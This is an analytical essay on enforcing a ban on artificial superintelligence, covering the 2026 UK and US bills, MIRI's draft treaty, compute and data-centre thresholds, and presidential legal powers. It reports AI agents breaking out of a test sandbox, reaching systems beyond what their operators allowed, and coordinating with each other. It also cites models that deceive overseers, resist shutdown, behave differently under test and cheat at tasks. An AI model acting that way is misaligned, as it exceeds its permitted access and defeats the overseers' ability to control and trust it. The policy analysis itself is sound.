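# Could a ban on advanced AI be enforced? Law, state force, investment and military programmes

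## What a ban would forbid and what a state can do to enforce it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a system, but some companies are trying to build one. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has described his firm as "a superintelligence research company", according to an article in the online magazine Persuasion by Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. In September 2026, British and American legislators introduced bills to prohibit ASI, and researchers at a Californian institute have drafted a treaty that would extend a similar rule worldwide.

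The bills came after a summer of incidents with AI agents, which are models that work through a task for hours or days with little supervision. Narayan (2026) described the incidents in *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to the British Parliament on 7 September. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Others reached real computer systems that their operators never meant them to touch, and in one case hundreds of agents coordinated with each other over several days. Nobody has called these agents superintelligent, but supporters of a ban argue that developers who lose control of today's models will not keep control of much stronger ones.

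Whether a state could enforce a ban on advanced AI systems depends first on what the ban forbids, and that depends on how companies make the systems.

### How companies make and sell a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building these systems requires specialised chips, which few companies can supply. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the overwhelming majority of the leading chips, as Miotti points out in Persuasion. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, the largest of which draw as much power as a small city.

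The chips are then used to train the model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that start out more or less random. Software feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds reward the model for finishing tasks, such as writing code that runs. Engineers choose the data and the procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished model follows, and they have to test for its abilities because they cannot work them out from the weights. This will matter for any law that defines its offence by what a system can do.

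Developers measure the computing work that goes into training, called compute, in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the American bill's temporary pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so ten thousand of them would need about a month to reach the bill's threshold. That is a large industrial job, but a big company could easily afford it.

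Training produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Most frontier developers keep the file to themselves and sell a hosted service, running the model on their own chips and answering customers' requests over the internet. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run them. A developer can switch off a hosted service for everybody in an afternoon, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

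### Development, deployment and computing capacity

A law could intervene at several points in this process, and the choice decides what inspectors would have to find.

A development ban prohibits training a class of AI system or researching how to build it. It applies before such a system exists. If the campaigners are right about ASI, it has to, because the police could not control a system able to overpower a government's security forces. Punishment would then help only if the threat of it deterred developers beforehand. Enforcement is difficult because a forbidden training run uses the same chips, buildings and staff as a permitted one, and much of the research consists of ideas that a few people can carry in their heads.

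A deployment ban forbids offering or using a system that may already exist. Sales are easy to police, since a company can hardly serve millions of customers in secret and an inspector can buy a subscription. Use inside the developer's own offices is much harder to detect. According to Narayan, all of the summer's incidents arose in testing or development environments, so a ban on sale alone would have prevented none of them.

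The third target is computing capacity. A state could limit who may buy advanced chips, how many they may put together, or what data centres they may build. Chips and buildings are physical, so officials can count them. But the same hardware runs ordinary AI services and scientific work, so a limit strict enough to stop ASI would also restrict a great deal of lawful activity. The limit may also weaken over time. Miotti concedes in Persuasion that better algorithms and more efficient chips could, within a few years, reduce the resources needed so much that monitoring became impossible.

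The proposals combine these targets. The British bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of ASI and have the state monitor and restrict "precursors". Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains these as resources or inputs that could contribute to building ASI. The American bill would permanently ban developing or deploying ASI and temporarily pause advanced AI below that level.

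### What stands behind an order to stop

Max Weber's classic account of the state helps explain why a company would obey a ban. In "Politics as a Vocation", a lecture he gave in Munich in 1919, the German sociologist defined the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a given territory. Burglars and rebels use force too, but in Weber's account only the state may rightfully use it or license others to do so. A security guard who restrains a thief, for example, acts with the state's permission. Weber also said that force is specific to the state but is neither its normal means nor its only one. People also obey out of custom, out of devotion to a leader, or because they accept the law as valid, and the state can resort to force when these reasons fail.

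Suppose a regulator orders a company to halt a training run, and the company carries on. The regulator can fine it, and if it refuses to pay, a court can have the money taken from its bank accounts. If the company still carries on, police can enter the data centre, cut the power, remove the machines and arrest the directors, who may go to prison. Officials seldom have to go that far, because the company's lawyers can foresee these steps, and so can its bank, insurer and electricity supplier, which do not want to be party to a crime. Most compliance requires no force, but fines and closure orders are effective because the state can use force if they are ignored.

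Two recent episodes involving Anthropic, another leading American developer, show the difference between using a legal power and relying on voluntary cooperation. According to Miotti's account in Persuasion, when the company released a model called Fable 5 in 2026, the Trump administration used export controls (rules under which certain goods, software or technology may not go to certain countries or persons without a licence) to bar foreign nationals from it. Anthropic then disabled both that model and a more powerful one, Mythos. The account mentions no raid or arrest. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis, as a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, notes. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's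 *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The cases also differ in other ways, especially because Anthropic is an American company.

Police can enter any data centre in the country, but someone has to tell them which one to enter and why. The American counterpart of AISI has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Neither body was set up to enforce a ban, and the United States has fewer specialists to draw on than Britain, despite being the larger state.

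Political will may be changing faster than the capacity to enforce a ban. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that governments become more willing to impose restrictions, despite the economic cost, once AI safety moves from technology ministries to defence and security agencies. The behaviour of the British and American governments has so far only partly matched this prediction.

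### Inside a country and between countries

Weber's definition covers a state's power only within its own territory. No authority can compel all states the way a state can compel everyone inside its borders, and most of the difficulty in enforcing a ban follows from that. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only where the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no officers to enforce its rulings. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision, including the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

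A treaty therefore holds only as long as its members think it serves them or fear what the others will do if they leave. In Persuasion, Miotti lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as responses to a country that builds ASI anyway. These can hurt, but they are measures taken by one sovereign state against another, which may retaliate or endure them.

A British statute would bind London-based Google DeepMind in whatever it does in Britain, but it would not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from training a model in the United States. Both sides of the British debate accept this limit. Narayan told Parliament that no country can address the risks alone, and offered continued work with international partners. The RUSI commentary agrees that Britain cannot solve the problem alone, but concludes that it should prohibit ASI at home first and then build a coalition of states to do the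 same.

A few governments have some power to restrict AI development abroad because they can enforce their own laws against key suppliers at home. The Netherlands cannot police a laboratory in Asia, but it can forbid ASML to ship a chipmaking machine there, because ASML is a Dutch company under Dutch law. The United States can do the same with Nvidia's chips. These controls do not cover chips that a country already holds or learns to make, and they are weakest against the states that control the suppliers, since no higher authority can enforce a ban on those states.

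### The proposals and where they stand

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025, is the broadest and least detailed of the current proposals. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably, but it includes no means of enforcement. Its signatories included Susan Rice, a former US National Security Advisor, Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

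In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, published a draft treaty that tries to provide the means to enforce a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would cap the compute in any training run, bring AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict some kinds of research. No government has adopted the treaty.

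ControlAI drafted Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament on 8 September 2026. The purpose clause in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* refers to preventing the development of ASI "within the United Kingdom". The bill would create criminal offences and require the government to seek a global ban. Sobel had already proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

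Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support. Parliament listed the second reading, normally the first full debate, for Friday 13 November. On Fridays set aside for private members' bills, MPs take the bills in order, and if time runs out, one MP can stop an undebated bill from advancing by calling "object". What happened to Sobel's bill that day is unclear. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate due on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. If that is right, MPs had not debated the bill six days earlier.

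In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). According to the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would create a cabinet-level agency to enforce the ban, with power to supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence (ASI) that anyone builds. Violators would face prison terms, and the bill would make it American policy to prevent ASI everywhere.

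The Senate and House versions of the bill were both in committee when Landes wrote, after the November midterm elections. According to Landes, Democrats won both chambers. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. Even if the new Congress passed the bill, President Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

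### Who supports a ban and who opposes it

Campaigners think that states could enforce a ban because advanced AI needs so much industry. Miotti's case in Persuasion rests on the small number of companies in the chip supply chain and the size of the data centres. He cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. This is good evidence that outsiders can find a large building, but much weaker evidence that they can tell what the computers inside are doing. Miotti also points out that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. That record shows restraint in using weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer parallel to a ban on development. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since it came into force in 1970. The treaty seems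 to have slowed the spread of the bomb without stopping every determined state.

Critics who call a ban unrealistic tend to start with China. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions has been that the United States would slow down while China carried on. A government that fears ASI may still refuse to stop developing it if it cannot check that its rival has stopped. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite deep distrust. However, that treaty abolished missiles that already existed and that inspectors could count.

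More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but left room for narrower measures against national-security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Part of the disagreement is over what the summer's incidents meant. Narayan thought that existing security practice and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them, which suggests a need for better controls rather than a ban.

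By the end of November Burnham's tone had sharpened, and he told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the "Manchester Compact" that he wants the G20 to agree. The compact is built on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and its four guardrails deal with human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. They do not include a ban on ASI, although a system that nobody could control would plainly breach the principle. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, has taken a position in between. In September he asked for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", and said he did not want a ban on innovation.

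President Trump opposes restriction outright. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He announced in the same speech that American documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so he may not have meant the same thing by the word as the bill's sponsors do. His policy is still clear, since he has dismissed the need for international guardrails and his administration treats AI as a race with China.

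The heads of the laboratories want slower development but have not asked for a ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that companies should pace the growth of capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both of theirs, agreed, The Jakarta Post reports. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Some of the industry's staff go further than their employers. A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind issued statements supporting the Sanders-Casar bill, the Los Angeles Times reports, though the engineer stressed that he was not speaking for the company.

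## Defining the offence so that a breach can be proved

A prosecutor must prove that the defendant committed the specific act the law forbids, and criminal courts in Britain and America require proof beyond reasonable doubt. "Building superintelligence" is too vague to prove to that standard. Drafters have tried to make the offence more precise by describing what the finished system could do, capping training compute, limiting the size of data centres, and forbidding certain lines of research.

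### Defining ASI by what it could do

The British bill takes the first approach. In ControlAI's draft, an AI system counts as ASI if its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities mean that it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Pinsent Masons quote the same definition from the bill as introduced, with one plural changed to a singular.

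Because the definition uses the word "can", the prosecutor does not have to wait for any damage, but she does have to prove an ability that nobody can safely test against the real army. The evidence would instead be tests of hacking or persuasion in a simulation, and an expert's opinion on how far the results carry over. The defence would call its own expert, and the two might also disagree about the conditions to assume. A model with money and an internet connection can do far more than the same model in a sealed room, and the draft does not specify which case the court should consider.

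The definition also does not mention intelligence. A hacking system that could disable military networks might qualify, even if it could do nothing else. The drafters may intend this, but it is not what most people mean by superintelligence.

The American bill instead compares the system with people. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September applied the term ASI to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", and to systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part seems to have narrowed by the time the sponsors introduced the bill. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and the Associated Press also uses "exceeds" rather than "match or exceed".

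The change is large. A chatbot that translates, drafts contracts and writes software arguably already matches human performance over a broad range of tasks, so the September summary could have outlawed products that millions of people use. Surpassing people in most fields is a higher bar, but a jury would still need to know who chooses the fields and whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist. Depending on the answers, ASI could be decades away or already on sale. The bill would ban acquiring and distributing ASI as well as developing and deploying it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, so customers would also need to know whether a product counts as ASI.

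Campaigners have not settled on one wording. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a separate proposal that defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". The "and" means a prosecutor would have to prove all three conditions.

### Whether the law can act before the harm

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina Hernandez (2025) criticised proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI about as capable as a person at most tasks) that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argued that a rule that defines the offence by its outcome cannot apply until that outcome has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

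That objection applies only partly to the two bills, since both test what a system is able to do and both forbid development. It still applies to the British offence of deploying or operating ASI, because somebody must have built the system before a court can find that it is ASI. The development offence applies earlier. It covers anyone who intentionally engages in activities "designed to develop" ASI, even if no working system exists. The evidence would be research plans, messages between staff and pitches to investors. A prosecutor would show the jury statements like Altman's description of OpenAI as a superintelligence research company. Such a statement would not be enough on its own, because a company that uses the word "superintelligence" may not mean a machine able to neutralise the police. Any competent legal department would also quickly remove the word from the company's documents.

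The usual reply to the objection is that the law can forbid the precursors of ASI. Hernandez herself recommends this, with strict liability, so that prosecutors need not prove intent. She points out that American export-control law already punishes people who supply restricted software without a licence, whatever they intended, and that European data-protection law fines companies for poor security before anyone has broken in. Her main model is nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres.

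The nuclear parallel is less exact than she suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons but never defines a nuclear weapon. The plutonium and uranium figures are quantities that inspectors aim not to lose track of, and the missile figures come from an informal export arrangement. These differences support her argument more than they weaken it, because the treaty's broad prohibition worked tolerably well only when officials could weigh plutonium and uranium, and AI has no agreed equivalent.

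Some people doubt that the definition needs to be so precise. TsviBT's earlier post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, asked whether a fuzzy definition is a problem, since courts decide every day whether a killing was murder or manslaughter without a bright line between them. Hernandez answers that society survives a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive one about AGI. Another reader, in the thread *Most "AGI ban" proposals define AGI by outcome*, replied that a campaign slogan doesn't have to contain the wording of the statute. Americans campaigned for an "assault rifle ban", and the resulting text dealt, among other things, with magazines that hold "more than 10 rounds" or that an owner could readily convert to do so. This is a fair defence of the campaigners, but the drafters of an AI ban still have to find something that police can count, as they can count the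 rounds a magazine holds.

The British draft lists four precursor skills: gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and other resources, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. The system must be able to do these things without meaningful human direction. Work designed to produce a "material improvement" in any of these skills counts as facilitating the development of ASI, which is itself an offence.

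The draft also covers recklessness. A developer is reckless if there was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating ASI and it went ahead where a reasonable developer would not have. The court presumes a substantial risk if the work materially improved one of the skills. But a model trained to write better software will usually also be better at breaking into it, a problem the draft acknowledges by requiring developers to manage such "transferable gains". Almost any new frontier model would therefore trigger the presumption, and the company would have to argue that it had behaved reasonably. In practice, this is much closer to a ban on improving general-purpose AI than the bill's title suggests.

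The draft would at least let a prosecutor act early. The difficulty would then be proving that something is "material", which the draft explains as what an expert in evaluating AI would consider "a meaningful increase". Ministers may set numerical thresholds, but these count as evidence without being conclusive, so each trial could depend on competing expert testimony.

The American bill has its own list, which includes resisting shutdown, deceiving human overseers, self-improvement and substantially speeding up AI research, according to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*. The Spanish site asks how anyone can measure such a capability before it does damage. A partial answer is to give the model a dummy network and see whether it breaks in, though such tests are more useful for convicting a developer than for clearing one. A break-in is good proof of the ability,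 but testers learn rather little from a failure, since the model might succeed next month with a better prompt or more computing time. Models may also behave differently when tested, and AISI research summarised by Mondaq (2026) suggests that their cheating at tasks could become harder to detect as they become more capable.

### Limits on training compute

A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments, because the prosecutor doesn't need to prove anything about the model's abilities. The draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither.

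Proving a breach requires evidence of the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated maximum for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, a thousand of them reach 10^24 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An investigator with purchase records and electricity bills could get close to the true total, even while the run was still going on.

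The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the same assumptions, they would pass 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval, in 18 days, but would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for outright prohibition. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could therefore be used for training that requires approval, but it would be too slow for a prohibited run as long as those assumptions held.

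Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and say they chose a cautious threshold for that reason. It would forbid new training runs on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Neither model would count as advanced AI under the Sanders-Casar bill, which starts its temporary pause at 10^25. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, would set the threshold for a federal testing programme at 10^26, according to the tracking site Congress Docket. The three thresholds span a factor of a hundred, although they trigger different consequences.

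Good drafting can close some of the loopholes. The American threshold counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer gains nothing by switching between the two. According to The Standard, the pause would also forbid modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, which would stop a company from calling the last stage of training a separate project. Other tricks are harder to catch. A developer could train several specialised models under the limit and combine them, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. It could also use the compute after training, by letting the model reason longer about each question. Scher and colleagues admit that this last method is an early sign of trouble for their approach, which relies on training staying expensive.

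A cap also applies regardless of a model's purpose, so a weather model counts towards it just as a chatbot does. MIRI's treaty would exempt specific applications such as self-driving cars, but each exemption adds a possible defence that the prosecutor must disprove.

### Limits on buildings

Six months before his ASI bill, Sanders proposed a more physical test. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in March as S. 4214, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on safety, jobs and the environment. A site under common ownership meets the bill's definition if it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", or if it has a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

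It should be easy to prove that a site meets the power test. The grid connection, the planning application and the cooling pipes all exist before the first training run, and proving that they exist doesn't require an expert's view of what a model might do. But the test applies to a building regardless of how it is used, so a liquid-cooled supercomputer of that size would count as an AI data centre even if scientists used it only to simulate the climate.

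It would also miss serious AI work. If each H100 draws 700 watts and servers, networking and cooling double this, ten thousand chips need only about 14 megawatts. That many chips could reach the 10^25 threshold in Sanders's later bill within about a month. A site drawing exactly 20 megawatts could hold some 14,000 chips, which would pass MIRI's cap of 10^24 in two days and reach 10^26 in about seven months.

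An operator could avoid the power test by using more floor space and putting fewer servers in each rack. A server with eight H100s needs roughly 10 kilowatts, so a site with one air-cooled server per rack would meet neither the rack power threshold nor the cooling condition, however many megawatts it draws in total. This would be harder with the newest chips, which manufacturers pack much more densely and cool with liquid.

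The prosecutor would then have to rely on "at scale", which the bill does not define. The phrase would probably cover ten thousand chips training a single model, but a hospital group that runs a diagnostic model for a few million patients could reasonably wonder whether it was covered too. So the precise figures do not protect smaller operators, and the clause that fills the gap is as vague as the outcome definitions.

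The moratorium would leave existing data centres running, so a company that already owned enough chips could still train any system it liked. S. 4214 could therefore slow the growth of computing capacity, but it was not written as a ban on ASI and could not serve as one.

### Bans on research topics

Compute caps and building limits do not cover the ideas that make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances towards ASI or would make the treaty harder to verify. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and want the restrictions to be narrow. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. For training runs between the two thresholds, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, since a new algorithm would be evidence that someone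 had done forbidden research.

The prosecutor would have to prove what the researchers were working on, using code, notebooks and the testimony of colleagues. This can be done long before any harm occurs, but the same work can also have innocent purposes. An engineer who finds a way to train a model with half the electricity cuts her employer's bill, but also makes it possible to train a more powerful model within the cap. A law that didn't require proof of her purpose would make her a criminal, but if proof were required, she could say she was trying to cut the electricity bill. A list of approved methods is easier to apply, because an inspector only has to show that the method is not on it, but researchers with innocent aims would also need permission to try anything new.

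The British draft singles out automated AI research and development, which it would punish as severely as developing ASI. The offence covers work to enable AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to do a substantial part of AI research, including the design of specialised chips. A system has material autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

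A company could therefore avoid the ban by having an engineer click "approve" at every stage without reading what the system proposes. The draft's definition of precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the draft has no such wording for automated research. Parliament could close this gap by adding one sentence. Without it, a judge might still read the same condition in, though criminal courts tend to resolve such gaps in the defendant's favour.

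### How a fixed threshold weakens

The case for restricting research rests mostly on Scher and colleagues' assumption that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third each year, as researchers find better algorithms. If so, a law that keeps its cap at 10^24 FLOP would permit a more capable model every year. After one year, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the law came into force. After five years, it would produce one that would have needed 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, far above the threshold in any of the bills.

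How fast this happens is uncertain. The threefold figure goes back to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute required for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their margin of error was five to fourteen months, which means a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold fall each year. They measured how well models predicted text, which is quite different from the ability to overpower a government. Their data also end in 2023 and come from years when anyone could work on the problem. A ban that drove most researchers out of the field would presumably slow the fall, though nobody knows by how much.

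The table applies these rates to the thousand-chip run described above. It gives the number of H100s that could produce the same model in the same 29 days.

| Years after the law takes effect | Slow (1.8-fold a year) | Central (threefold) | Fast (5.3-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 552 | 333 | 189 |
| 2 | 305 | 111 | 36 |
| 3 | 168 | 37 | 7 |
| 4 | 93 | 12 | 1 |

At the central rate, the run fits within MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips before the end of the fourth year, compared with two and a half years at the fast rate and seven at the slow rate. After that, a small company could train the forbidden model on equipment it may lawfully keep without monitoring. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven on its own. A jump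 of that size would equal almost two years of progress at the central rate, and might come without warning.

A limit in megawatts weakens faster than a limit in FLOP. Better algorithms weaken both, but more efficient chips weaken only the megawatt limit, because they let a 20-megawatt building do more operations each year.

Legislators can respond by lowering the threshold. The Sanders-Casar bill would have the head of its new department adjust the figure annually, and parties to MIRI's treaty could change theirs. To keep pace with a threefold annual fall, the American threshold would have to drop from 10^25 to about 1.2 × 10^23 within four years. A run of that size takes about 86,000 chip-hours, which costs less than $200,000 if an H100 rents for two dollars an hour. The law would then apply to university departments and start-ups as well as a few giant companies. Research restrictions would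 delay this, which is the best argument for them, even though a breach of them is harder to prove in court than a breach of the other three rules.

### Signs that the definition is failing

The earliest sign that developers are designing around the law would probably be a cluster of training runs just below the limit, with many reported at 9 × 10^24 operations and hardly any at 1.1 × 10^25. Some of this clustering is ordinary compliance, because the limit is meant to keep runs below it. The limit fails if models below it keep gaining the abilities it was meant to prevent, so a regulator would have to test those models as well as count the operations used to train them.

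This has already happened with chip exports. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, based partly on how fast the chips could exchange data. Nvidia then produced versions for the Chinese market with connections just slow enough to be allowed, and the US government rewrote the rule a year later. Hernandez expects the same to happen with compute caps, with in-house lawyers identifying the grey areas and advising their employers how to use them.

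If an outcome-based definition failed, defendants would be acquitted because experts could not agree on whether an improvement was meaningful or, in the United States, because a judge found the statute unconstitutionally vague. Prosecutors might then stop bringing cases, and it would be hard to tell whether everyone was obeying the law or nobody could prove a breach. Drafting errors could have a similar effect. ControlAI's draft attaches the fine for ignoring mandatory precautions to section 13(7), which covers a minister's duty to review an assessment. The offence is in section 13(9), which, read literally, carries no penalty.

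Frequent amendment is harder to interpret. The British draft would require ministers to review the reasoning behind their precautions at least every six months, and changing a number every year is sensible in a field that moves this fast. It is more worrying if each new training method leads to an amendment months after developers have adopted it. Prosecutors cannot apply the new wording to work done before it took effect, so a developer that keeps changing its methods could avoid breaking the law indefinitely.

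## Finding the legal power to prohibit, close and seize

An official needs legal authority to stop a training run or seize a company's chips. Congress has given American presidents several broad powers over technology and industry, mostly with wars, foreign enemies and trade in mind. A president who wanted to stop ASI immediately would have to start with those powers.

### What an American president can order today

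| Law | What officials can order | What it leaves out | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | No chips, software or technical knowledge to go abroad, or to foreign nationals in the United States, without a licence | Work that Americans do at home for American use | 20 years |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A freeze or ban on dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest | Threats that arise inside the United States | 20 years |
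| Defense Production Act (1950) | Priority for defence orders, allocation of scarce materials and facilities, reports from companies | A plain ban on making something | 1 year |

Export control law works fastest. The Commerce Department can write to a single company and impose a licence requirement with immediate effect, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. Courts have little room to intervene, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary judicial review rules. The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident. An order like the one over Anthropic's Fable 5 can therefore disrupt a laboratory that employs many foreign researchers. But a company would not be exporting anything if it kept the model in the United States and staffed the project only with citizens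 and permanent residents.

A president may use the emergency powers act only against a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and a laboratory in San Francisco is not a foreign threat. He might argue that a foreign shareholder, such as the Japanese investor SoftBank in OpenAI's case, has an interest in the company's property, but he would still have to identify a threat from abroad.

Judges have also read the act strictly. In 2020 two of them blocked President Trump's orders against the video app TikTok, partly because the act protects the exchange of "informational materials" such as films and publications. A developer could argue that this protection also covers a chatbot's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The decision did not affect the power to block foreign transactions, but it suggests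 that courts might reject a domestic AI ban based on general words about regulating trade.

The Defense Production Act does apply at home. President Biden relied on it in October 2023 when he ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The act's power to allocate materials could in principle go further than reporting. Officials used it to ration steel, copper and aluminium during the Korean War, and a president might use it to direct advanced chips to defence work and leave none for a forbidden run. He would first have to find that the chips were scarce, that national defence depended on them, and that the military could not get enough of them otherwise. Those findings would be awkward to justify if his real aim was to stop anybody using the chips.

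A US president also cannot seize data centres without authorisation from Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because he had no such authorisation.

Federal agencies and local governments have a few powers, though lesser ones than the president's. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models in 2021, but the company had agreed to a settlement after the commission accused it of deceiving users about their pictures. Local governments can refuse permission for new data centres, but they have no say over what a company trains in an existing one. American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in the November midterms and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to Landes, who notes that the voters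 were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

### What the Sanders-Casar bill would add

Congress could close most of these gaps with a statute. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) that Congress may forbid patients to grow marijuana at home for their own use, because doing so affects the national market. So a federal ban could almost certainly cover a model that a company trains for its own use and never sells.

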